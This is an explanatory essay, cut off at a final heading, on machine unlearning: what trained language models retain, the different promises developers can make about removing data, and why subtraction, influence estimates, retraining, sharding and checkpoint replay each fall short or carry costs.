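# What AI developers can honestly promise about what their trained models contain

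## What a trained model holds and the kinds of promise made about it

Machine unlearning research looks for ways to remove particular data or knowledge from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Part of the demand comes from law, since people in the European Union have a right to have their personal data erased. Authors and publishers ask for it when a model recites their books, and some safety researchers want it for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers respond with statements about what their models contain. Several sound alike but concern different things, such as a file on a disk, a training run or a chatbot's replies. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model is made and what it contains after training.

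### From documents to weights

A language model consists of *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, which a training algorithm adjusts when the model makes mistakes. For a language model, a mistake is a poor prediction. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability, and repeats this on more text. Developers don't write individual facts into chosen places in the weights. The finished model also runs without its training documents, so a developer could delete them all and the model would answer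 exactly as before.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a family of models from Swiss public institutions in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The first generation trained on 15 trillion tokens in *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage of training, which produces a base model. *Fine-tuning* changes the same weights through shorter training on chosen examples, and can turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. A developer then usually builds a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a model such as GPT-5 with a chat window, web access and filters on what goes in and comes out. Adding a filter changes what users see but not the model's weights.

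A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training or release, and developers save many. Training of the smaller Apertus 1.5 started from a checkpoint of Apertus 1.0, and the project published the base model, a checkpoint after each of several fine-tuning stages, and the final release. The differences between checkpoints are large enough to study. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares about twenty pretraining checkpoints from each of several models to find the order in which abilities appear. A promise about "the model" may therefore refer to any of a dozen checkpoints.

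The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own computers, and people use the model by sending requests to it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, change and keep. The developer cannot recall those copies, and whoever runs one can leave out the filters.

### Passages, facts and abilities

A trained model's weights hold things ranging from exact wording to general skill. *Memorisation* is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data word for word or nearly so. Researchers usually test for it by giving the model the beginning of a passage. Under one definition listed in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a passage counts as memorised if the model completes it verbatim when given only the tokens just before it. A looser definition also accepts small differences. *Extraction* means getting the text out through the model's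 replies. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats memorisation as broader than extraction, because someone might reconstruct the text by examining the model in another way.

No model can hold all its training text like this. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. The smaller Apertus model is several times larger than any model in the paper's experiments, but if the figure still holds, its weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. That is about one five-hundredth of a bit for each token of the first generation's training text. This is an average, so it doesn't show whether the weights hold any particular page in full.

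A learned fact is less tied to wording. A model can state that Paris is the capital of France in sentences that no document contains. A general ability, such as drawing a conclusion from premises in the question, is further still from any particular text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, give some evidence that these shade into one another. They split weight matrices in a 7-billion-weight model into components, ranked them by how strongly the model's error, averaged over many texts, reacts to a change in each, and deleted the low-ranking ones from three layers. These are components that matter to few texts. Then they measured how much of its earlier score the model kept:

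| Task | Share of the earlier score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from the weights alone | 74–86% |
| Answering with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

After the edit, accuracy on very common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. These results come from one kind of edit on one model family, and a lower score does not prove that the knowledge has left the weights. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a model keeps memorised text in a separate store that could be emptied without affecting anything else.

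Facts and abilities also differ in where they come from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had contributed to a model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Among the 500 most influential documents, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for a smaller model and 30% for a larger one, but they almost never found the answers to the mathematical questions. A document that influenced one calculation of a slope tended to influence others too, typically because it demonstrated the procedure. The study covers only simple mathematics and a sample of the training data, and its influence scores are approximations. If its findings are roughly right, someone who wants to remove a fact can at least start by looking for the documents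 that state it, but there is no such list of documents for a skill.

### Removal and suppression

A database stores a patient's record in a row, which can be deleted without changing the other rows. A model has no rows, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find one piece of information among the weights and delete it. They separate two goals that the word "unlearning" now covers. *Removal* eliminates the influence of given training data on a model's weights, while *suppression* stops a model from showing something that its weights may still hold.

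The *forget set* is the data or knowledge to be removed, and the *retain set* is what should stay. The most direct way to remove the forget set is to train a new model from scratch without it, but this is usually too expensive for large models. This *retrained model* is the standard for cheaper methods, which aim for *retrain equivalence*, meaning that the unlearned model should behave as the retrained one would. Developers can also remove unwanted material before training, which is called *data filtering*. Suppression means training a finished model further to steer it away from certain replies, or adding filters to the system around it.

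Much of the argument in Bogen and colleagues' paper depends on a distinction between observed and latent information. Observed information is what the training data literally contain, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. Latent information is what the model can derive from the data. If one document reports that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no document states this. Removal acts on discrete pieces of observed data, so it doesn't work on knowledge that many documents jointly support. For example, formulas for some toxic molecules follow from an ordinary school chemistry course, and a developer who deleted everything they follow from would have to delete the course.

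Bogen and colleagues derive five mismatches from this between what people want from unlearning and what it does. First, suppression cannot replace removal, because the information may remain in the weights, and a law that demands deletion may not accept that. Second, removing information does not guarantee that it will stay out of the outputs. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on freely licensed pictures, but it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's holiday photographs of him. (A forget set drawn too narrowly could explain this case, but not the paper's other example, in which a model produces a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like.) Third, outputs depend on the user's input as well as the model, so a user can paste the missing information into the question and have the model reason about it. Fourth,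 harmless outputs can be put to harmful uses. Fifth, both removal and suppression tend to damage other knowledge unintentionally.

Suppression is still a worthwhile goal in its own right. The same paper observes that people who complain about a model often care mainly about its outputs.

### Four promises about one medical record

In 2022 an artist who goes by Lapine found photographs from her medical file among the entries of LAION-5B, a collection of some 5 billion captioned web images (Ars Technica, *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set*, 2022). Her doctor had taken them in 2013. Developers had used parts of the collection to train well-known image generators. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the path of such data from a website to an archive of the web, then to a table of links, a downloaded dataset and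 finally a model. LAION had published only the table of links. When someone asked for leaked medical records to be removed from the collection, one of its creators gave the accurate but largely unhelpful reply that the website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

An invented case shows how far accurate statements about trained models can differ. A clinic mistakenly publishes a page with a patient's name, her town and her diagnosis, epilepsy. A developer copies the page along with billions of others and trains model A on them. Months later, the patient complains.

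**"We deleted your data from our datasets"** is true once the developer has found the page in its training files and erased it. But model A's weights were set before the deletion and haven't changed since, so it would be false to tell her that her record did not influence this model.

**"This model was not influenced by it."** The developer now trains model B from scratch without the page, so the statement is true of model B. A neighbour types in the patient's name, her town and the two medicines he has seen on her kitchen table, and asks what is wrong with her. Model B answers "epilepsy" because it has learned from thousands of other documents what those medicines treat. Bogen and colleagues describe a case of this kind. Even if model B only guessed, the neighbour has the diagnosis, and a promise that the model "will not output it" has failed unless its wording excludes correct guesses.

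**"This model will not output it."** Suppose the developer had instead kept model A and fine-tuned it to decline questions about the health of private individuals, and it does so whatever its customers ask. The weights may still hold the record. Suppose someone with a copy of them then trains the model a little further on other people's medical notes, and the diagnosis comes back. Further training that brings back removed knowledge is called *relearning*, and it is often short. The promise held for the customers, but a promise that nobody could get the record out would have been false.

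The promise **"Nobody can get it out of this model"** covers people who hold the model's weights as well as people who type questions, and it includes extraction methods that nobody has invented yet.

Satisfying one of the four promises does not always mean satisfying the ones before it. A developer that never trains on the page but keeps it in an archive can truthfully make the second promise but not the first. After fine-tuning, Model A satisfies the third but not the second. The fourth implies the third, but it can hold even if the page left a faint trace in the weights, as long as no one could reconstruct the page from that trace.

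### What makes such a promise checkable

"We removed your data from our AI" could mean any of the four, and nobody can test it as it stands. A developer could instead say, "On 1 August we deleted this page and eleven near-copies from our training files; the model we released on 3 September started from random weights and never trained on them." An auditor with access to the files and the training logs could discover if that statement were false.

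One difference is that the second version specifies what the promise covers. In the first, "it" might be one web page, every copy of the page, the diagnosis in any wording, or anything from which a reader could infer the diagnosis. Even when the material is clearly defined, it is hard to find. The curators of CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image–text pairs, ran software to detect and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images. An honest promise about "all photographs of you" would have to allow for such misses.

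A clear promise about a trained model specifies which version it covers. A statement about the final release of Apertus 1.5 doesn't establish anything about the base model that the project published alongside it. A statement about a chatbot may be true only because of a filter that isn't included with the downloadable weights.

The third and fourth promises must also specify against whom they hold and how much effort that person may spend. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why both matter. The paper compares the probability that a model generates a passage from its training data with the probabilities for similar text it cannot have trained on. For one 70-billion-weight model and some books, even a probability of 10<sup>−27</sup> was too high to be explained by predictable prose, so it counted as evidence of memorisation. Yet someone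 sampling replies would need about 10<sup>27</sup> attempts to see such a passage once. The paper therefore reserves "extractable" for memorised text that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of queries. A person who holds the weights and already suspects what the passage says can check more easily, by calculating the probability directly.

Anyone with a model's weights can also retrain it, and for open-weight models *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious fine-tuning. The *relative relearning cost* is one measure of how much retraining it takes to undo unlearning. It is the amount of training an unlearned model needs to regain the removed knowledge, divided by the amount needed by a model that never had it. When this ratio is near one, an attacker gains almost nothing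 by starting from the unlearned model.

The last thing to state is the evidence, and each promise calls for a different kind.

| Promise | What it is about | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| "We deleted your data from our datasets" | Stored files | A search of the files and their copies |
| "This model was not influenced by it" | The history of the weights | Training data and logs, including those of any earlier checkpoint the model started from |
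| "This model will not output it" | Behaviour in use | Replies to a stated range of questions |
| "Nobody can get it out of this model" | The weights under attack | Attempts at extraction and relearning, with stated access and budget |

One kind of evidence does not readily substitute for another. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a passage from a model is not evidence that the model never trained on it, because models do not memorise everything and a given extraction method does not recover everything they have memorised. The second promise, that a model never trained on a passage, therefore needs the training record, which outsiders can seldom see. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked what developers disclose about pretraining. Of 27 entries for open-weight models, 23 gave the size of the training data to the paper's standard, five explained how the developer had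 acquired the data, and none gave enough detail for anyone to reproduce the data. Apertus is an exception, because Xu and colleagues publish a list of every dataset, with versions and licences, so outsiders can at least look for a particular page.

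## Why one document's influence cannot be subtracted afterwards

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps. A developer could record every step, but undoing those that used a particular document would not correctly remove its influence, even in a model with a single weight.

### What one training step does

A step starts from the model's error, or *loss*, on one example or a small batch of them. The *gradient* of the loss tells the algorithm, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The algorithm then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

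w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> − η ∇L(w<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

Here w<sub>t</sub> is all the weights before step t, x<sub>t</sub> is the example, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The learning rate η scales the step. The gradient depends on both the example and w<sub>t</sub>, which depends on every earlier step. The same document therefore changes the weights differently depending on what came before it.

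Take a model with one weight, w, which starts at 0. Each example is a number y that moves w by 0.5(y − w), half of the way towards y. (This is the formula above with a loss of ½(y − w)² and a learning rate of 0.5.)

| Training examples | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| 2 alone | 0 + 1 = 1 | – |
| 2, then 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

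Suppose the model trained on 4 and then 2, and someone asks for the 4 to be removed. The log shows that the 4 moved w by +2, and subtracting that gives 0. But a model trained on 2 alone ends at 1. The log entry is accurate, but the 4 also affected the second step. Because the 4 had already moved w to 2, the second step was 0 instead of 1. The log records that change in step size under the 2, even though the 4 caused it.

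With one weight, the log is easy to correct. Each later step halves whatever the earlier ones contributed, so the 4's net effect is 1, and subtracting 1 from 2 gives the right answer. A neural network has no such fixed factor, because how much a later step changes an earlier contribution depends on the weights at that moment, which the unwanted document helped to set.

In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed plain subtraction for real networks. The developer records which examples were in each batch and how each batch changed the weights, then subtracts the changes from every batch that held the person's data. The three researchers note that this does not reproduce training without those batches, because the later updates would have been different. On small image classifiers, the method still protected the deleted data against the two kinds of attack they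 tried, and accuracy fell only slightly when few batches were subtracted. A developer who used the method could truthfully report that result, but the result would not justify the promise "This model was not influenced by it".

*Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) works out what the subtraction leaves behind. It approximates the final weights as the starting weights plus two sums. The first sum adds up the step that each example would have caused at the starting weights. It doesn't depend on order, and removing one example from it takes little compute. The second sum collects the interactions, meaning the ways each step changed later steps, and it does depend on order. In the one-weight model, the first sum is 2 + 1 = 3 for both orders, while the interactions come to −1 for "4, then 2" and −0.5 for "2, then 4".

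Removing a document from the interactions requires a separate calculation for almost every training step, and each calculation takes at least as much computation as a gradient. With one example per step, the total is about as much computation as training again. Larger batches reduce it proportionally, but Thudi and colleagues still judged it too much and left the interactions in place. Their estimate of the resulting error grows with the number of steps, how far the weights have moved and the curvature of the loss.

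Two training runs on identical data can end at different weights, because training draws its batches in random order and parallel computation adds further variation. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) note this in *Machine Unlearning*, and therefore count unlearning as successful if it produces the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as training without the data would. They also observe that a developer cannot return to the model as it was before training on a document unless the developer saved a checkpoint at that point.

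### Deletion can require new learning

A model retrained without some of its data can learn things the original model never learned, so removing that data's influence is not always a matter of subtraction. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove this in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*. In their construction, every example has an easy clue to the correct label and a harder one, which the model can read only by combining two inputs. The harder clue indicates the correct label in most of the data and the wrong label in a small group, whose inputs are scaled so that the two effects cancel out. A model trained on all the data relies on the easy clue and never learns the harder one. Without the small group, the harder clue becomes useful, and a retrained model relies on it almost entirely.

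To match the retrained model, an unlearning method would have to teach the original model something it never learned. The group can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the data. *Gradient ascent*, which reverses training by raising the loss on the forget set, reaches the right balance of clues in this construction, but it can need nearly as many steps as retraining.

The construction is artificial and doesn't show how often ordinary deletions behave this way. Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on a small image classifier after removing 20% of its training data. They measured how many features of the model retrained without that data were missing from each unlearned model when it processed photographs of flowers. None did better than the original model, which had unlearned nothing.

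### Retrain equivalence and the order of training

Retrain equivalence is a more modest goal than matching the retrained model's weights, because it requires only matching behaviour. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an average squared distance of at most ε, a chosen tolerance, between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a set of test inputs. The paper studies *local unlearning* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. These methods are attractive because the compute they need does not grow with the trillions of tokens that the developer wants to keep.

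Language models train in stages. Yu and colleagues ask whether one local method can bring two models that went through the same stages in different orders to the same retrained target. They prove that, for a simple kind of model, gradient ascent cannot do this once it has run for enough steps.

The simple model is linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. It has more weights than the data can determine, so many sets of weights fit equally well. One copy trains on dataset A and then B, and the other trains on B and then A. Each stage penalizes moving far from the previous stage's weights. Both copies then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set.

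The proof follows the difference Δ between the two copies' weights. When one copy's update is subtracted from the other's, the forget set's target values cancel, which leaves

Δ<sub>t</sub> = (I + M)<sup>t</sup> Δ<sub>0</sub>, with M = (2η/k) X<sup>⊤</sup>X

where X holds the k inputs of the forget set and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Each step therefore stretches the difference in every direction that the forget set's inputs span, and leaves it alone in all others. With randomly drawn data, the two training orders almost surely leave some difference in the stretched directions, and a test set of at least k inputs will detect it. From some step onwards, the average squared distance between the two copies' predictions is at least C(1 + ρ)<sup>2t</sup>, where C and ρ are positive constants. Two models that are both close to one target must be close to each other. Eventually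 these are not, so at least one of them has missed.

The one-weight model shows the same thing. One copy ended at 2 after training on "4, then 2", and the other ended at 2.5 after "2, then 4". Removing the 4 correctly would leave both at 1. A step of gradient ascent on the 4 changes w by −0.5(4 − w), which moves the first copy from 2 to 1, the correct value, but the second only from 2.5 to 1.75. The step also widens the gap between the copies from 0.5 to 0.75, and another step widens it to 1.125. Someone who uses this method without knowing the training order can't tell when to stop.

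The theorem guarantees nothing about the first few steps of gradient ascent, and nobody runs it for long enough to ruin the model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and try to close it with experiments. They took five Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 14 billion weights and fine-tuned each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals, which were the forget set, came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets kept their order. All four versions of a model therefore share one retrained target, because leaving out the refusals gives the same course of training every time.

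Each version then went through one pass of unlearning by gradient ascent or by one of two related local methods, NPO and SimNPO. For gradient ascent, the table shows the fall in the average log probability of the refusals and 20 rewordings of them, so a higher number means more forgetting. The learning rate was smaller for the two largest models, so the rows can't be compared.

| Base model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
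|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama, 8B | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama, 13B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

The models forgot most slowly what they had learned last. This held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method (the paper mentions only one exception, but its scores contain two). In the largest Qwen model, gradient ascent even made the refusals more likely when the model had learned them last. Unlearning also changed mathematics accuracy as a side effect, and for the 13-billion-weight Llama and the 14-billion-weight Qwen, that change differed by over 20 percentage points between training orders. Some versions of the smaller Llama models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps, so testing their answers beforehand would not have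 revealed the problem.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-weight Llama model a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders. They then unlearned one of the two compliant wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned that wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely.

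These experiments cover fine-tuning, not pretraining, and the team repeated them with different random seeds for only one small model. They also never trained the retrained model, which is the target for these methods. The argument doesn't depend on having it, because models that have moved far apart cannot all match one target, but without it nobody knows how far each version was from that target. I think the results are good evidence that a local method's success depends on the model's training history, which is not an input to the method, but weaker evidence about how large the error would be for a document from pretraining.

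The result leaves three routes open. A method may use the retain set as well as the forget set, the developer may have prepared for deletion during training, or a certified procedure may rely on stronger assumptions about the model or on more access to data. According to Yu and colleagues, a method can ignore the training history, use only the forget set, or reach retrain equivalence, but it can't do all three. A developer usually knows its model's training history and could in principle adapt a method to it, though the paper doesn't show how. Someone who downloads an open-weight model often doesn't know that history.

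Using the retain set does not solve the problem by itself, because a model can learn some of the same things from the retain set and the forget set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, consider a forget set drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on any test set, because they are unseen examples of a familiar kind. For 1,000 deleted examples, their bound puts the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more below 1.4%. A method that makes the model fail on the deleted examples therefore moves it away from the retrained model. In logistic regression with correlated data, they prove that combining ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set can leave a model further from the retrained model than doing nothing would.

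Deletion requests arrive one after another. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) reports that the result of successive edits to a model depends on their order too, and more strongly when the edited concepts overlap.

### Estimating influence instead

If a document's influence can't be subtracted, a developer might still hope to measure it. *Influence functions*, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate how a model's loss on some query would change if one training example counted slightly less. Nobody has to retrain anything. In its basic form, the score is

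influence = ∇L(query)<sup>⊤</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(document)

The rightmost term, the document's gradient, gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights. H, the *Hessian*, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse adjusts the push for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. The query's gradient converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the answer.

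The influence function works well for simple models. If training sets a weight w to the average of a thousand numbers, removing one of them, y, shifts w by (w − y)/999, and the influence function predicts (w − y)/1000. Its derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neural networks usually meet neither condition.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence estimates with the results of actually retraining models after removing single examples. The two agreed for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks. The paper attributes most of the mismatch to what the calculation estimates rather than to numerical error. In a network, the usual calculation approximates what would happen if someone started from the finished model and reduced the weight of one example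 while keeping the predictions close to what they were. That can be useful for finding mislabelled data, but it doesn't estimate how the model would have differed if it had never been trained on a particular person's medical record.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) brought the technique to large language models with this revised understanding. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise interprets its scores as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of the result of retraining without it.

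In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts or grammatical patterns. For the cases that only the full model had learned, they checked whether influence functions ranked the supporting sentences highly. Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind for one grammatical pattern, but the best figure for facts was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact named only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France.

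The same experiment shows that a model's knowledge of a fact can depend only weakly on the sentences that state it. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, and many that named only one. The Wikipedia model's accuracy on the facts its corpus supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some of the remaining correct answers may be good guesses, since the test was multiple choice, and the search will have missed a few sentences. Still, a page's low ranking is poor grounds for telling its author that the page made no difference. Sindlinger and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, blaming or removing the wrong data. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) report in *f-INE* that, because of randomness in training, one example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next.

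A developer that can replay the whole training run can estimate influence much more accurately. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix every random choice and trace each example's effect through all the later steps, including the interactions that plain subtraction misses. When they dropped random 1% portions of the data and retrained, their predictions correlated with the results at 0.96 for an image classifier, where earlier methods reached 0.25, and at 0.97 for the fine-tuning of a 2-billion-weight language model. The predictions become less accurate as the dropped portion grows. The training procedure also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard procedures often don't.

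This takes three to five times as much computation as the training run for each answer studied. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this by measuring combinations of many answers at once, and reports tests on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights. A developer could use such a method to tell a patient how one particular answer would probably have changed if her record had been left out, but the model in use would still be the one trained on that record.

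## Retraining without the data, and what it costs

A developer that wants to tell the patient truthfully, "This model was not influenced by it," needs a different model, and the only general way to get one is to train again from random weights without her page. This works for any architecture and training order, because a document that was never used in training cannot have changed a weight. Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks because retraining leaves some questions open.

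A retrained model can still work out the same fact from other sources, as model B did when it inferred epilepsy from two medicines. Retraining also excludes only the material the developer found. If a web archive held a second copy of the clinic's page and the search missed it, the new model has still trained on the record and the promise is false, however much the retraining cost. A search can also be thorough but too narrow, as may have happened with the holiday photographs of Mickey Mouse.

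### What a training run costs

A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Computing the gradients takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each for *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering. The rule gives about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per model. The team measured 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which is higher mainly because they saved memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. Their Nvidia H100 chips averaged 558 trillion operations per second, so one run took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 chips.

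The table applies that speed to two larger runs, assuming a rental price of $2 to $4 per chip-hour. The figure for the larger Apertus model comes from the rule, and the figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from the research group Epoch AI, which lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 15,600 | $31,000–63,000 |
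| Apertus, 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.1 million | $6–13 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 250 million | $0.5–1 billion |

Newer models may well have passed Grok 4, since Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Those estimates spread the price of the chips over their working life instead of assuming that developers rent them.

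Retraining a model costs less than developing it did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research, most of which a developer would not have to repeat. Synthetic data would have to be generated again if the model that wrote it had trained on the patient's page. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the developer would also have to repeat every training stage after pretraining, and the safety tests. None of the figures above shows the cost of these later steps separately.

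According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One extra training run on the scale of Grok 4 would cost 5–10% of that. A company of this size could afford such a run occasionally, but not every time someone asks it to delete a page.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the work so that a deletion affects only part of it. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

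1. The developer splits the training data at random into S *shards*, with each document in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange nothing during training.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in R slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, it runs all S models and takes a majority vote or averages their predictions.

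To delete a document, the developer retrains the one model that was trained on it, starting from the checkpoint before the document's slice and leaving the document out. The other models were never trained on the document, so the result is as free of it as if the developer had retrained all S models. With 20 shards, one deletion takes at most a twentieth of the compute of full training, and slicing reduces that by up to a third on average.

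The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive in batches. A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so K deletions are expected to touch this share of the shards:

1 − (1 − 1/S)<sup>K</sup>

If 20 deletions fall at random across 20 shards, an average of 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, of the shards need retraining. At 60 deletions the share is 95%, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at around three requests per shard.

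They point out that real deletion requests are rare, on the order of one for every million items in a dataset. But the amount of retraining depends on the number of requests per shard, which grows with the size of the dataset. At that rate, O'Brien and colleagues' main training set of about 410 million web documents would get about 410 deletion requests, which would almost certainly touch all 20 shards. Copies spread each deletion across more shards. If the clinic's page has eleven near-copies scattered at random, deleting the page and its copies touches about nine shards.

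A developer that can predict who will ask for deletion can group those people's data in a few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest this for a company that operates in countries with different privacy laws. But they warn that people whom models treat unfairly may be more likely to withdraw their data, so grouping their data could make the model's predictions less fair.

Accuracy suffers because each model learns from little data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder task with a thousand kinds of image, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the model's five best guesses missed the correct label in an additional 19% of cases.

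That set-up also produces 1,000 checkpoints. For a model the size of the larger Apertus, at two bytes per weight, they would fill about 140 terabytes. The developer could probably manage that much storage, but it would also have to run 20 models for every reply.

Starting each shard's model from the same pretrained model recovers most of the accuracy lost to sharding. In a test with ten shards, accuracy fell by about four percentage points. But deleting anything from the pretrained model then requires retraining it, and for a language model, the pretraining data includes the web pages.

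### Replay from a saved checkpoint

A developer with a single model can also go back to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the unwanted document and rerun the rest of training without it. In the previous section's one-weight model, that means returning to a weight of 0, skipping the 4 and training on the 2, which gives the correct weight of 1.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, did this for language models with up to 2.8 billion weights. During training, the software logs the examples in each small batch, their order, the random seed and the learning rate. After a deletion request, it loads the last checkpoint from before the first affected step and repeats the logged steps, with a blank in place of each deleted example. For the largest model, every weight exactly matched that of a separate run with the same blanks. The log took up 4 megabytes, compared with 11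 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

The experiments have limits that affect what a developer can promise. They continued training pretrained models, so they didn't test removing a page from pretraining. They also ran on one chip at a time, while large developers train on thousands. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug in the shared code could have gone unnoticed.

"The model trained without the data" is also ambiguous. When Abdullah X packed the remaining examples into full batches instead of leaving blanks in place of the deleted ones, the resulting weights were different. Neither model was trained on the deleted examples, so a developer that claims an exact match should specify which one it means.

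Replay saves little time when deletions are scattered. If training passes through the data once and the m deleted examples are spread at random, the developer can expect to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training, even with a checkpoint saved just before the first deleted example. For the 2.8-billion-weight model, deleting a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 seconds for the original training. Training with several passes increases the share that must be repeated, because every example already appears in the first pass. With five passes, deleting even one example means repeating about 90% of the training on average.

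| Random deletions in one batch | Sharding: share of 20 shards to retrain | Replay: share of one pass to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% |

Replay takes less computation when the deleted material came late in training. In a smaller model, deleting examples from near the end required only 41% of the steps. A developer could therefore train last on the data it is most likely to have to delete, such as material under a licence that will expire. It would need to plan this, like sharding, before training starts. Bogen and colleagues observe that developers cannot add such methods to an existing model like the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.

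### Models assembled from separate parts

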